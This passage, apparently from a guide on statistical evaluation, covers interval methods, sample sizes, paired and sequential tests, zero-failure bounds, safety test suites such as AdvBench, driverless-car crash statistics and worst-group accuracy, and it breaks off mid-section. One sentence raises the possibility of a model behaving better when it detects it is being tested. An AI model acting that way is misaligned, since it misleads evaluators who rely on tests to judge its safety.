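Real test results are messier than simulated coin flips. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied 12 classification tasks and 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumour. Each group had results from 19 models. For every model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial tests of each size from that distribution and checked how often the intervals contained the true value.

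With 10 images, the Wilson interval for accuracy had a median coverage close to 95%, compared with 91% and 88% for two common versions of the bootstrap. Beyond 25 images the difference was too small to matter. Despite its good coverage, the interval at 10 images was typically about 50 percentage points wide, which is too wide to be informative.

In classification, the worst coverage failures came mostly from tests where some classes were much rarer than others. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on each class, needed about three times as many images as plain accuracy to reach 94% coverage. It also has a larger standard error when a class is rare. Suppose a test has 980 images of a common condition and 20 of a rare one, and a model gets 80% of each right. The standard error is 1.3 points for accuracy and 4.5 points for balanced accuracy, and nearly all of the 4.5 points comes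 from the 20 rare images.

### How many cases a given precision takes

André and colleagues found that a reliable and precise interval needs from a few dozen to several thousand images, depending on the task and metric. An interval 10 points wide typically needed about 50 images in segmentation and 250 in classification. Segmentation probably needs fewer because each score summarizes thousands of pixels, while a classification is either right or wrong. An evaluator with few adverse cases may therefore learn more by recording a graded outcome, such as how far a car strayed from its lane, if that outcome matters to the decision.

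For rare failures, a fixed width makes little sense, because a margin of 5 points is useless on a failure rate of 0.1%. It is better to ask for a *relative precision* ε, such as a margin of 50% of the rate itself. To find the necessary number of cases, set the half-width of the Wald interval equal to ε*p*:

$$z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\varepsilon p$$

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

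$$n\approx\frac{z^2(1-p)}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the number of cases needed grows as 1/*p*. A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many cases.

| True failure rate | Cases for ±50% | Cases for ±20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 860 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 960,000 |

Multiplying *n* by *p* gives the expected number of failures, which is about *z*²/ε² for any small rate. This is 15 failures for a relative precision of ±50% and 96 for ±20%. Fifteen failures in 15,000 cases therefore give about the same relative precision as 15 in 150,000.

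If *p* is a conditional failure rate, *n* counts only adverse cases. When 1% of inputs are adverse, an evaluator who samples at random needs about 14,000 inputs to get the 140 adverse cases in the top row.

These numbers are for planning, and the final interval will not be symmetrical. With 15 failures in 15,000 cases, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends from about 44% below the estimate to 65% above it. The formula also requires a guess at *p*, usually from a pilot or an earlier system. If the true rate is half the guess, the test needs twice as many cases. It needs still more if cases share a source, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) predicts the increase from pilot data.

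### Telling two systems apart

Comparing two systems usually takes more cases than measuring one, because both results contain chance errors. The evaluator has to choose a difference that the test should be able to detect, and the test's *power*, which is the probability of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference is that large. A common choice is 80%. If the systems have true failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and run on separate sets of cases, each system needs

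$$n\approx\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *z*_{α/2} is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and *z*_β is 0.84 for 80% power. To tell a conditional failure rate of 10% from one of 5%, this gives

$$n\approx\frac{2.80^2\times(0.0900+0.0475)}{0.05^2}\approx 430$$

adverse cases for each system. At a prevalence of 1%, each system needs about 43,000 random inputs, even though one of them fails twice as often as the other.

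With only 100 adverse cases per system, the power falls to about 27%, so the test will usually miss the true difference of 5 points. If the test does find a significant difference, it will be an overestimate, because a difference has to be at least 7 points to be significant with so few cases. A published improvement from a small adverse test is therefore likely to shrink when someone repeats the test.

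Evaluators can estimate how strongly a small test favours one of two systems. Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing a few thousand random values from each system's beta distribution and subtracting system B's values from system A's in pairs. The middle 95% of the differences is an interval for the true difference in failure rates, and the share above zero is the probability that A fails more often than B. If A fails on 10 of 100 cases and B on 5 of 100, the probability that B's true failure rate is lower is about 90%, although the interval still includes zero. That may be enough for someone who must choose now and would lose little by choosing wrongly.

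### Running both systems on the same cases

Adverse cases are scarce, so giving each system its own set is wasteful. When two systems run on the same cases, only the *discordant* cases, which exactly one system fails, help show which is better. If the systems are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that fails a discordant case. *McNemar's test* gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

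If A alone fails on 12 cases and B alone on 3, the difference is significant at the 5% level, because a fair coin gives a split at least this uneven in only 3.5% of sets of 15 tosses. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used this exact form of the test to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B word by word. With five or fewer discordant cases, even a completely one-sided split cannot reach the 5% level, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

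The number of shared cases needed to detect a difference *d* is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,p_{\text{disc}}}{d^2}$$

where *p*_disc is the share of discordant cases. For failure rates of 10% and 5%, the saving depends on how far the two systems fail on the same inputs:

| Design | Discordant cases | Adverse cases to collect in total | Random inputs at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
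| A separate set for each system | – | 860 | 86,000 |
| Shared set, failures unrelated | 14% | 440 | 44,000 |
| Shared set, A also fails on half of B's failures | 10% | 310 | 31,000 |
| Shared set, A also fails on all of B's failures | 5% | 160 | 16,000 |

Testing two systems on the same cases halves the number of cases to collect, even if their failures are unrelated. Any further saving comes from overlap between their failures, which is often considerable because difficult inputs tend to be difficult for every system. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated the required number of questions for 40 pairs of language models. The paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the unpaired formula (range 1.33 to 5.39). This test requires each model's results on individual questions, so two published averages are not enough.

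Turned round, the formula gives the difference that an existing test can detect with 80% power:

$$d\approx(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{n}}$$

With 100 shared cases, 10% of them discordant, this is about 9 points. A true difference of 6 points would still be significant about half the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) used this formula to audit systems that answer questions about videos. One change improved accuracy by 3.0 points and another by 3.5. The 3.0-point gain was the stronger evidence because the two versions compared rarely disagreed.

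Small adverse tests often have far fewer cases than these numbers. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on questions with accompanying text that was complete, incomplete, contradictory or missing. In German with incomplete text, GPT-4o-mini was 14.3 percentage points more accurate, but McNemar's test gave a *p*-value of 0.39. These figures fit a test of 28 questions in which only GPT-4o-mini was right on 8 and only Gemini was right on 4. At that rate of disagreement, detecting a 14-point difference with 80% power would take about 165 questions. With missing text, the models disagreed on fewer than five questions, and the researchers did not run McNemar's test.

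### Stopping early

Stopping as soon as the answer looks clear saves money on labelling, but it makes ordinary intervals and tests unreliable, because they assume that the evaluator fixed the number of cases in advance. Each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false finding. Suppose two systems are equally good, and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false finding is then about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%.

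Some published procedures don't account for this. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) recommends repeating a language model's task until the Wilson interval for its success rate is narrower than a chosen target or the budget runs out. With a target width of 10 points, testing can stop after 51 runs if one has failed, but not if five have, which is about the number expected at a true failure rate of 10%. The procedure therefore tends to stop early when a low failure count is partly luck. The resulting error is milder than the error from stopping at a favourable result, and it becomes small when the target is narrow, but it is worst in short tests with few failures.

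Confidence sequences, which Voráček used to save samples in randomized smoothing, solve the problem properly. A 95% confidence sequence has one interval after each case, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. It allows the interval after *n* cases an error probability of 6δ/(π²*n*²). These probabilities add up to δ over all *n*, so the chance that any interval in the series is wrong is at most δ. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus

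$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(\pi^2n^2/(3\delta)\bigr)}{2n}}$$

To check a system against a limit, the evaluator keeps testing until the whole interval lies above or below the limit. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this stopping rule to decide whether a model's rate of false statements is acceptable.

With the simple construction, showing that a system is below a 20% limit takes about 890 cases if its true failure rate is 10%. A fixed-size test with 80% power takes about 110. Part of the difference comes from allowing unlimited looks at the results, but much of it arises because the formula assumes the largest possible variation between cases, which is far too pessimistic for low failure rates. More refined sequences give narrower intervals. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models'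 results to predict which questions a new model will get right and to choose which to ask next. The interval stays valid even if the predictions are poor.

When adverse cases are scarce, a few planned looks at the data are usually more practical. An evaluator who plans to look four times can use a 98.75% interval each time, so that the four error probabilities add up to at most 5%. These intervals are about 27% wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

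An evaluator can also fix the number of failures instead of the number of cases. About 15 failures give a precision of ±50%, so an evaluator who wants that precision can keep testing until the fifteenth failure. This method doesn't require a guess at the failure rate, but the length of the test can't be known beforehand. Dividing 15 by the number of cases, *n*, slightly overestimates the rate because the test always ends on a failure. Using 14/(*n* − 1) instead corrects this.

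### What to settle before the test

The evaluator should choose the interval method, like the metric, before seeing any results. Suppose a company will accept a system only if the upper end of the interval for its failure rate in fog is below 30%. If the system fails 2 of 20 test cases, the company would reject it using the Clopper-Pearson interval, which ends at 31.7%, and narrowly reject it using the Wilson interval, which ends at 30.1%. The company would accept it using the Wald interval or a one-sided version of Clopper-Pearson, which puts the whole 5% error above the upper bound and gives 28.3%. A one-sided bound is legitimate for a question about a maximum, provided that the company chose it beforehand.

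The acceptance limit should be set first. In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026) begin by turning a business need into a number, requiring a credit-card fraud detection system to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The limit largely determines the size of the test. If the system really catches 99%, a test needs roughly 1,300 fraudulent transactions to have 80% power to show that the system meets the requirement. A company that has only 200 should know before it starts that this is too few.

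Next, Albertini and colleagues draw a sample in which each type of case has its real share. This is sound for an overall rate, but testing a limit on a rare type of case requires enriching the sample with that type. They then compute a bootstrap interval and divide the distance between the result and the limit by the distance between the result and the nearer end of the interval. They call a value above 2 excellent. This index depends on the size of the test as well as the quality of the system. If the limit is 95%, a system that catches 96% of frauds scores about 0.8 when tested on 1,000 frauds and 2.6 when tested on 10,000. Reporting the interval and the limit is more informative than reporting the index.

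The evaluator should also write down the confidence level, the number of cases or the stopping rule, and the number of planned looks at the data. When comparing two systems, the evaluator should add the smallest difference worth detecting and whether both systems will run on the same cases.

Small groups also need a rule for undefined scores. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) shows that scores for small groups move in large jumps and that some metrics become undefined. With 15 frauds, the share caught changes in steps of 6.7 points, so a system can meet a 95% minimum only by catching all of them. Precision is undefined if the system flags nothing. The evaluator should decide before seeing the results whether to drop such groups from the report or score them as zero or as perfect, because the choice can change the conclusion.

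## Judging a test that saw no failures

A driving system that passes all 300 foggy drives in a test has an observed failure rate of zero. Its true rate may still be well above zero, because a system that fails on one foggy drive in 500 would pass the same test 55% of the time. The Wald interval has zero width here, so it doesn't show this uncertainty. The evaluator can instead calculate the *zero-failure bound*, the highest failure rate compatible with zero failures at a stated confidence level.

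### The rule of three

If each case fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% bound is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the *rule of three*:

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred clean cases therefore put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate (0.99% by the exact formula). For 20 clean cases, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula 13.9%, so the rule is slightly conservative. For 99% confidence, the rule uses 4.6 instead of 3.

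If 1% of inputs are adverse, a random sample of 300 contains about three adverse inputs. Even if the system handles all three correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate on adverse inputs is 63%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 30,000 random inputs, with no failures on the adverse ones.

The cases also have to be independent. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a method for detecting faults in the components of a simulated decision-making policy. It raised no consistent false alarm on any of 20 healthy components. They reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, which met the 20% tolerance they had fixed beforehand. The experiment ran almost 3.5 million simulated episodes, but they counted components because episodes are not independent. Counting each component again under different levels of demand gives 0 of 54 and an upper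 limit of 5.4%, but this treats repeated tests of the same 20 components as new evidence.

A company that plans to show a failure rate below 1% by running 300 cases without a failure needs a system whose true rate is well below 1%. A system with a true rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 0.07%.

If the company plans a 473-case test from the start, it can see one failure and still show that the failure rate is below 1%. If it instead extends a 300-case test after seeing a failure, the chance of accepting a system whose true failure rate is 1% rises from 5% to about 7.5%. The plan should state how many failures it allows, even if the number is zero.

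### How much the prior matters

With a uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate is below *u* after *n* clean cases is

$$P(p\le u)=1-(1-u)^{n+1}$$

After 300 clean cases, this reaches 95% at *u* = 0.99%, practically the same as the zero-failure bound. Other priors that also sound neutral give different answers:

| Prior | 95% upper limit after 300 clean cases |
|---|---|
| All rates from 0 to 100% equally likely | 0.99% |
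| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that favours rates near 0 and 100% | 0.64% |
| Every order of magnitude from one in a million to 100% equally likely | 0.23% |

With 30 failures in 3,000 cases, the same three priors give limits between 1.31% and 1.35%, so the choice of prior matters little. A test with no failures rules out high rates, but the relative probability of the low rates still depends largely on the prior. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian limit after such a test should therefore publish the prior with it.

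Under the uniform prior, the probability that the next *m* cases will all be clean, after *n* clean ones, is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 300 clean cases, that is about 50% for the next 300 and 3% for the next 10,000.

### The evidence in a clean result

An evaluator can keep the prior out of the calculation by reporting only how far a result should move anyone's beliefs. Kaur, whose preprint comes from the research arm of the security company APIsec, does this for tests of harmful outputs. The method compares two hypotheses about a model, an elevated failure rate *p_u* and an acceptable one *p_s*. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the chance of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

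$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. Kaur expresses the strength of the evidence in *bits*, where each bit halves the odds. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a clean run on all of them is worth very different amounts at different rates:

| | 1% or 0.5%? | 0.1% or 0.05%? |
|---|---|---|
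| Likelihood ratio | 0.073 | 0.77 |
| Evidence for the lower rate | 3.78 bits | 0.375 bits |
| Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% | 7% | 44% |

A test with no failures favours the lower rate more strongly than any other result on the same prompts. Kaur calls this maximum strength of evidence the test's *evidential ceiling*, and it depends on the number of independent trials. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate takes 458 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. The required shift should depend on what is at stake. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

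Kaur also argues that when harm is common enough, seeing no failures is stronger evidence than seeing one. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, it provides 1.4 times as many bits. Both results favour the lower rate, since the elevated rate predicts about five failures and the lower one about three. Kaur's formulas imply that a single failure favours the elevated rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%.

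### Whether the attack can tell safe from unsafe

The same calculation applies to an attack by a skilled tester. Suppose that a whole campaign of attempts succeeds with probability *q*₁ against an unsafe model and *q*₀ against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If they are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits. If both are 90%, a failed campaign provides none, because it was equally unlikely against either kind of model. (A campaign might "succeed" against a safe model because the judge counts harmless answers as dangerous.)

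Kaur concludes that the strength of a test as evidence depends on how much its success rate differs between safe and unsafe systems. That difference cannot be measured by attacking a single model. The argument is sound, and it is a reason to prefer skilled testers to longer lists of prompts. But a campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

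*q*₁ and *q*₀ are difficult to estimate, and Kaur's values are illustrations. To measure *q*₁, a laboratory must repeat the whole campaign on a reference model that it knows to be unsafe. If nine of ten campaigns succeed, the Clopper-Pearson interval for *q*₁ runs from 55% to 99.7%. With *q*₀ fixed at 10%, one failed campaign against the new model could then provide anywhere from 1.0 to 8.5 bits of evidence. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would also make the campaign look more informative than it is. Estimating *q*₀ is even harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe.

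### Eight test suites, and two assumptions

Kaur applied these formulas to eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 items. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of showing no failures, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would have no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time and none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.01%, even the largest suite would show no failures 81% of the time.

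Detecting an improvement takes more prompts than bounding a failure rate. The power to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59% across the suites, and 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. All these figures are calculated from the size of each suite and an assumed failure rate, not from any model's results. The suites also measure different things. One consists of multiple-choice questions, and the 250 items that Kaur counts from another are safe prompts for detecting excessive refusals.

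The calculations assume independent trials, but paraphrases of the same prompt are not independent. In the extreme case, AdvBench's 520 prompts might amount to 52 groups of ten paraphrases that always succeed or fail together. The 3.78 bits would then fall to 0.378, and the zero-failure bound would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%. Real prompts are rarely that closely related, but correcting for their similarity can only weaken the evidence from a test with no failures.

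Kaur's other main assumption is that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The bits for 520 clean prompts change considerably with a different ratio:

| Acceptable rate, as a share of the elevated rate | Elevated rate 1% | Elevated rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths | 0.76 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Half | 3.78 bits | 0.375 bits |
| A tenth | 6.79 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Zero | 7.54 bits | 0.75 bits |

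Halving is a moderate choice, and the conclusion about rare failures does not depend on it. Even if the alternative is a model that never fails, 520 prompts without a failure provide less than one bit of evidence against a failure rate of 0.1%. More prompts would help, as would a test designed to make failures more frequent in a known way.

### When the required rate is too low to test

Aviation's strictest limit is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one system and 340 years for a thousand running in parallel. The classic statements of this problem are two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) recounts the central argument that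 some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could give enough confidence in them. Such requirements were called "ultra-high reliability" in the 1993 literature.

Driving is less demanding but still difficult, as Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need

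$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, about four million clean miles are enough.

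### Adding other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before it goes on the road, from simulations, inspections and earlier products. A Bayesian calculation can use that knowledge, but a complete prior requires more detail than anyone can justify, and after a test with no failures the result is sensitive to those details. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial description of the prior, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is at most one hundredth of the human rate". Of all the priors that fit this description, it uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

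Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, the engineering goal, and let *p* be the limit that the company wants to demonstrate. With no failures in *n* miles, the least favourable prior puts θ at exactly ε and the rest just above *p*, where unsafe cars are hardest to detect. The confidence that the rate is at most *p* is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

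Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives the number of clean miles needed. In the table, *p* is the human death rate and ε is one hundredth of it. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The strong prior cuts the requirement to 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But those miles only raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which is about one bit of evidence, so the case for the cars depends mostly on whether the 90% prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the share of similar, similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of safety faults. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at least 90%, a company would need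 29 such systems, all free of safety faults. Few makers of driverless cars have a record like that. A strong prior is easier to defend for a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional means.

The method requires many more miles after a failure. Suppose that the company wants to show a rate of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles and starts out 90% confident that it meets this goal. Without a death, it needs about 190 million miles. After one death, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Much of the increase comes from the lowest rate that they assume any car could achieve, which they set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% at that rate, where a death would be almost impossible. With a minimum of one in 10¹² miles,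 the formula gives about 2.2 billion miles. The choice of minimum hardly affects the requirement when there are no deaths.

Software updates cause a similar problem. If version A has driven 69 million miles without a failure and the company is 99% sure that version B is no less safe, version B needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the company is only 80% sure, version B needs about 170 million, more than version A did. Other researchers have relaxed further assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for the possibility that one failure makes another more likely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company expands its fleet in stages. Safe operation at each stage supports a conservative prediction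 for a limited period ahead, so the risk stays small while there is little evidence.

### What 271 million driverless miles can resolve

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, adjusting for where its cars drive. Its published reductions imply roughly these counts:

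| Severity | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo now has enough miles to resolve all three. With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but even the low end is far from zero. Counting errors are a greater worry. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether a crash was serious, so it can't classify crashes whose reports it hasn't obtained. Five more serious crashes would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 86%.

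Three of the five areas had no serious crashes at all, and the rule of three shows how differently to read those zeros:

| Area | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | 95% upper limit, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

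A crash-free record is significant at this level only where human drivers would have had at least three crashes. Despite the "100% reduction" in Atlanta, Waymo's crash rate there could still be above the human rate. The Austin result is borderline because a two-sided interval would raise its upper limit to 0.175, slightly above the human rate.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles, but that requirement applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. Waymo itself considers its mileage too low to detect a significant difference. At the 2013 human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that mileage. After a single death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet ten times safer than human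 drivers would have about a one in four chance of a death within 275 million miles.

In an undated critique, *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo, at its rate of deployment at the time, would need about 20 years without a death to show that it matches average human drivers. Waymo has since grown, and its total mileage rose from a little over 220 million miles in March 2026 to 271 million in June. At that pace, it would drive another 275 million miles in about 16 months. Koopman's timetable is therefore out of date, but he is still right that the evidence on deaths is missing.

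The most useful outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the road-safety institute IIHS. It covers less driving, about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68% fewer of them than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own. IIHS also found that Waymo was the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

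These comparisons pool many software versions because, Waymo argues, splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. They are therefore better evidence of the fleet's past record than of the latest release's safety. They also cover few of the conditions that matter most for an adverse test. The comparisons exclude freeways, and Waymo's five areas get hardly any snow, so the 271 million miles give no useful upper limit on how often its cars would crash in a snowstorm.

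## Comparing many adverse conditions with few cases each

Developers of a driving system will want to know which adverse conditions, such as fog, hail, low sun or wet roads at night, it handles worst. Suppose they collect 500 adverse cases, 25 for each of 20 conditions, and the system's true accuracy is 90% in every condition. The observed accuracies will still differ by chance. The lowest of the 20 will average about 78%, and there is a 77% chance that at least one condition gets a perfect score. A bar chart of the results would seem to show a weak spot, even though the system is equally accurate in all 20 conditions.

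The more conditions there are, the worse the unluckiest one will look. With a true accuracy of 90% everywhere, the lowest observed accuracy averages:

| Number of conditions | 25 cases each | 250 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 88% |
| 20 | 78% | 86% |
| 100 | 73% | 85% |

If chance errors are roughly normal with standard deviation *s*, the expected gap between the true accuracy and the lowest of *m* observed accuracies is at most *s*√(2 ln *m*). This bound grows slowly with the number of conditions, while *s* is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases in each. Cutting the number of conditions from 20 to five therefore lowers the bound less than testing ten times as many cases per condition.

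### Worst-group accuracy with up to 144 groups

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built *Stylized Meta-Album*, a collection of images in which they could choose the number of groups. They used style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the look of another picture, to render birds, plants, aircraft and other subjects in 20 styles. A group is one class of subject in one style, so *K* classes and *K* styles make *K*² groups. The experiments ranged from 4 groups (*K* = 2) to 144 (*K* = 12). In the training images, each class appeared mostly in one style, so the models could learn to recognise the style instead of the subject.

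As *K* rose, worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy in any group) fell to or near zero on the textures and the aircraft. In several collections this happened even though accuracy over all groups stayed relatively high. Mussard and colleagues explain the fall by treating the groups' accuracies as independent draws from one distribution, whose expected minimum can only go down as the number of draws goes up. If the draws are normally distributed, the expected minimum is 1.0 standard deviations below the mean with 4 groups and 2.6 below it with 144. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a model with *K* = 12 also has the harder task of choosing among twelve classes instead of two.

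When several models all score close to zero in their worst group, worst-group accuracy is useless for choosing among them. The researchers propose *top-M worst-group accuracy*, the average accuracy over the *M* lowest-scoring groups. They used *M* = 3 to choose training settings on validation data, then judged the chosen models by worst-group accuracy on test data. On the texture images, this gave higher worst-group accuracy for *K* of 4 or more than choosing by worst-group accuracy did. It also helped at larger *K* on most of the other collections they tried, though not on the dog photographs. With *K* = 8 on the textures, even choosing by plain accuracy worked slightly better than choosing by worst-group accuracy.

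Averaging the three lowest observed accuracies makes the metric less noisy, but most of the bias remains. In the example with 20 equally good conditions, this average is about 81%.

### Merging conditions, correcting for many tests and collecting more cases

An evaluator can merge conditions that have few cases into larger categories. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly groups shrink when attributes are combined. Its test set of 5,000 diabetes patients included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, but only 6 of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age band and race or ethnicity, 8 had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Evaluators often leave such groups out or combine them as "other", which can hide harm to any one of them. If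 a system fails on 30% of foggy drives and 10% of rainy ones, a merged category with equal numbers of each has a failure rate of 20%, which is too low for fog and too high for rain. Merging makes more sense when the conditions are expected to cause failures in the same way, and the evaluator should decide whether to merge before seeing the results.

Testing each condition separately adds more chances of a false alarm. Suppose the developers flag any condition with a failure count that would occur less than 5% of the time at the usual failure rate of 10%. With 25 cases per condition, the threshold is six failures. If all 20 conditions have the usual failure rate, the chance of flagging at least one is 49%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, leaving 0.25% for each condition. This raises the threshold to eight failures and cuts the chance of any false alarm to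 about 4%. But it makes real problems harder to find. A condition with a true failure rate of 30% reaches six failures 81% of the time, but reaches eight only 49% of the time.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged conditions. The evaluator computes a *p*-value for each condition (the probability of a result at least this bad if the condition were no worse than usual) and sorts the *m* values from smallest to largest. The evaluator then compares the *i*-th value with *iq*/*m*, where *q* is the tolerated share of false alarms, and flags every condition up to the last one whose value is at or below its limit. This procedure is reasonable when a flag leads only to more testing, but Bonferroni is safer if a flag would take a product off the market.

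*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to critical-care patients. Using more than 250,000 admissions from two databases, it looks for groups in which two models with similar overall performance disagree about individual patients. It identified patients with cardiac diagnoses as such a group in both databases. A smaller group, defined by age as well as cardiac diagnosis, also had high estimated disagreement, but even with this much data the estimate was too uncertain for the study to class the group as a high priority.

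If the conditions have different numbers of cases, new cases improve the estimates most where there are fewest. At a failure rate of 10%, twenty more cases reduce the standard error from 12 percentage points to 6 in a condition that had six cases, but only from 1.22 points to 1.20 in one that had 600. If the conditions have the same number of cases and the aim is to find the weakest, the evaluator should add cases to those that look worst so far. In the example of 20 conditions, 250 new cases could give 50 each to the five lowest-scoring conditions. The evaluator should score the new cases separately to avoid bias from regression to the mean.

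### Partial pooling, step by step

Results from other conditions can improve an estimate when no new cases are available. If a system fails on about 10% of cases in most kinds of weather, an evaluator has some reason to doubt a failure rate of 40% from ten drives in hail. *Partial pooling* (also called shrinkage) accounts for this by moving each condition's result towards the overall mean, with the largest adjustments to results based on few cases.

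Suppose that most of the 20 conditions have 25 cases and that the overall failure rate, μ, is 10%.

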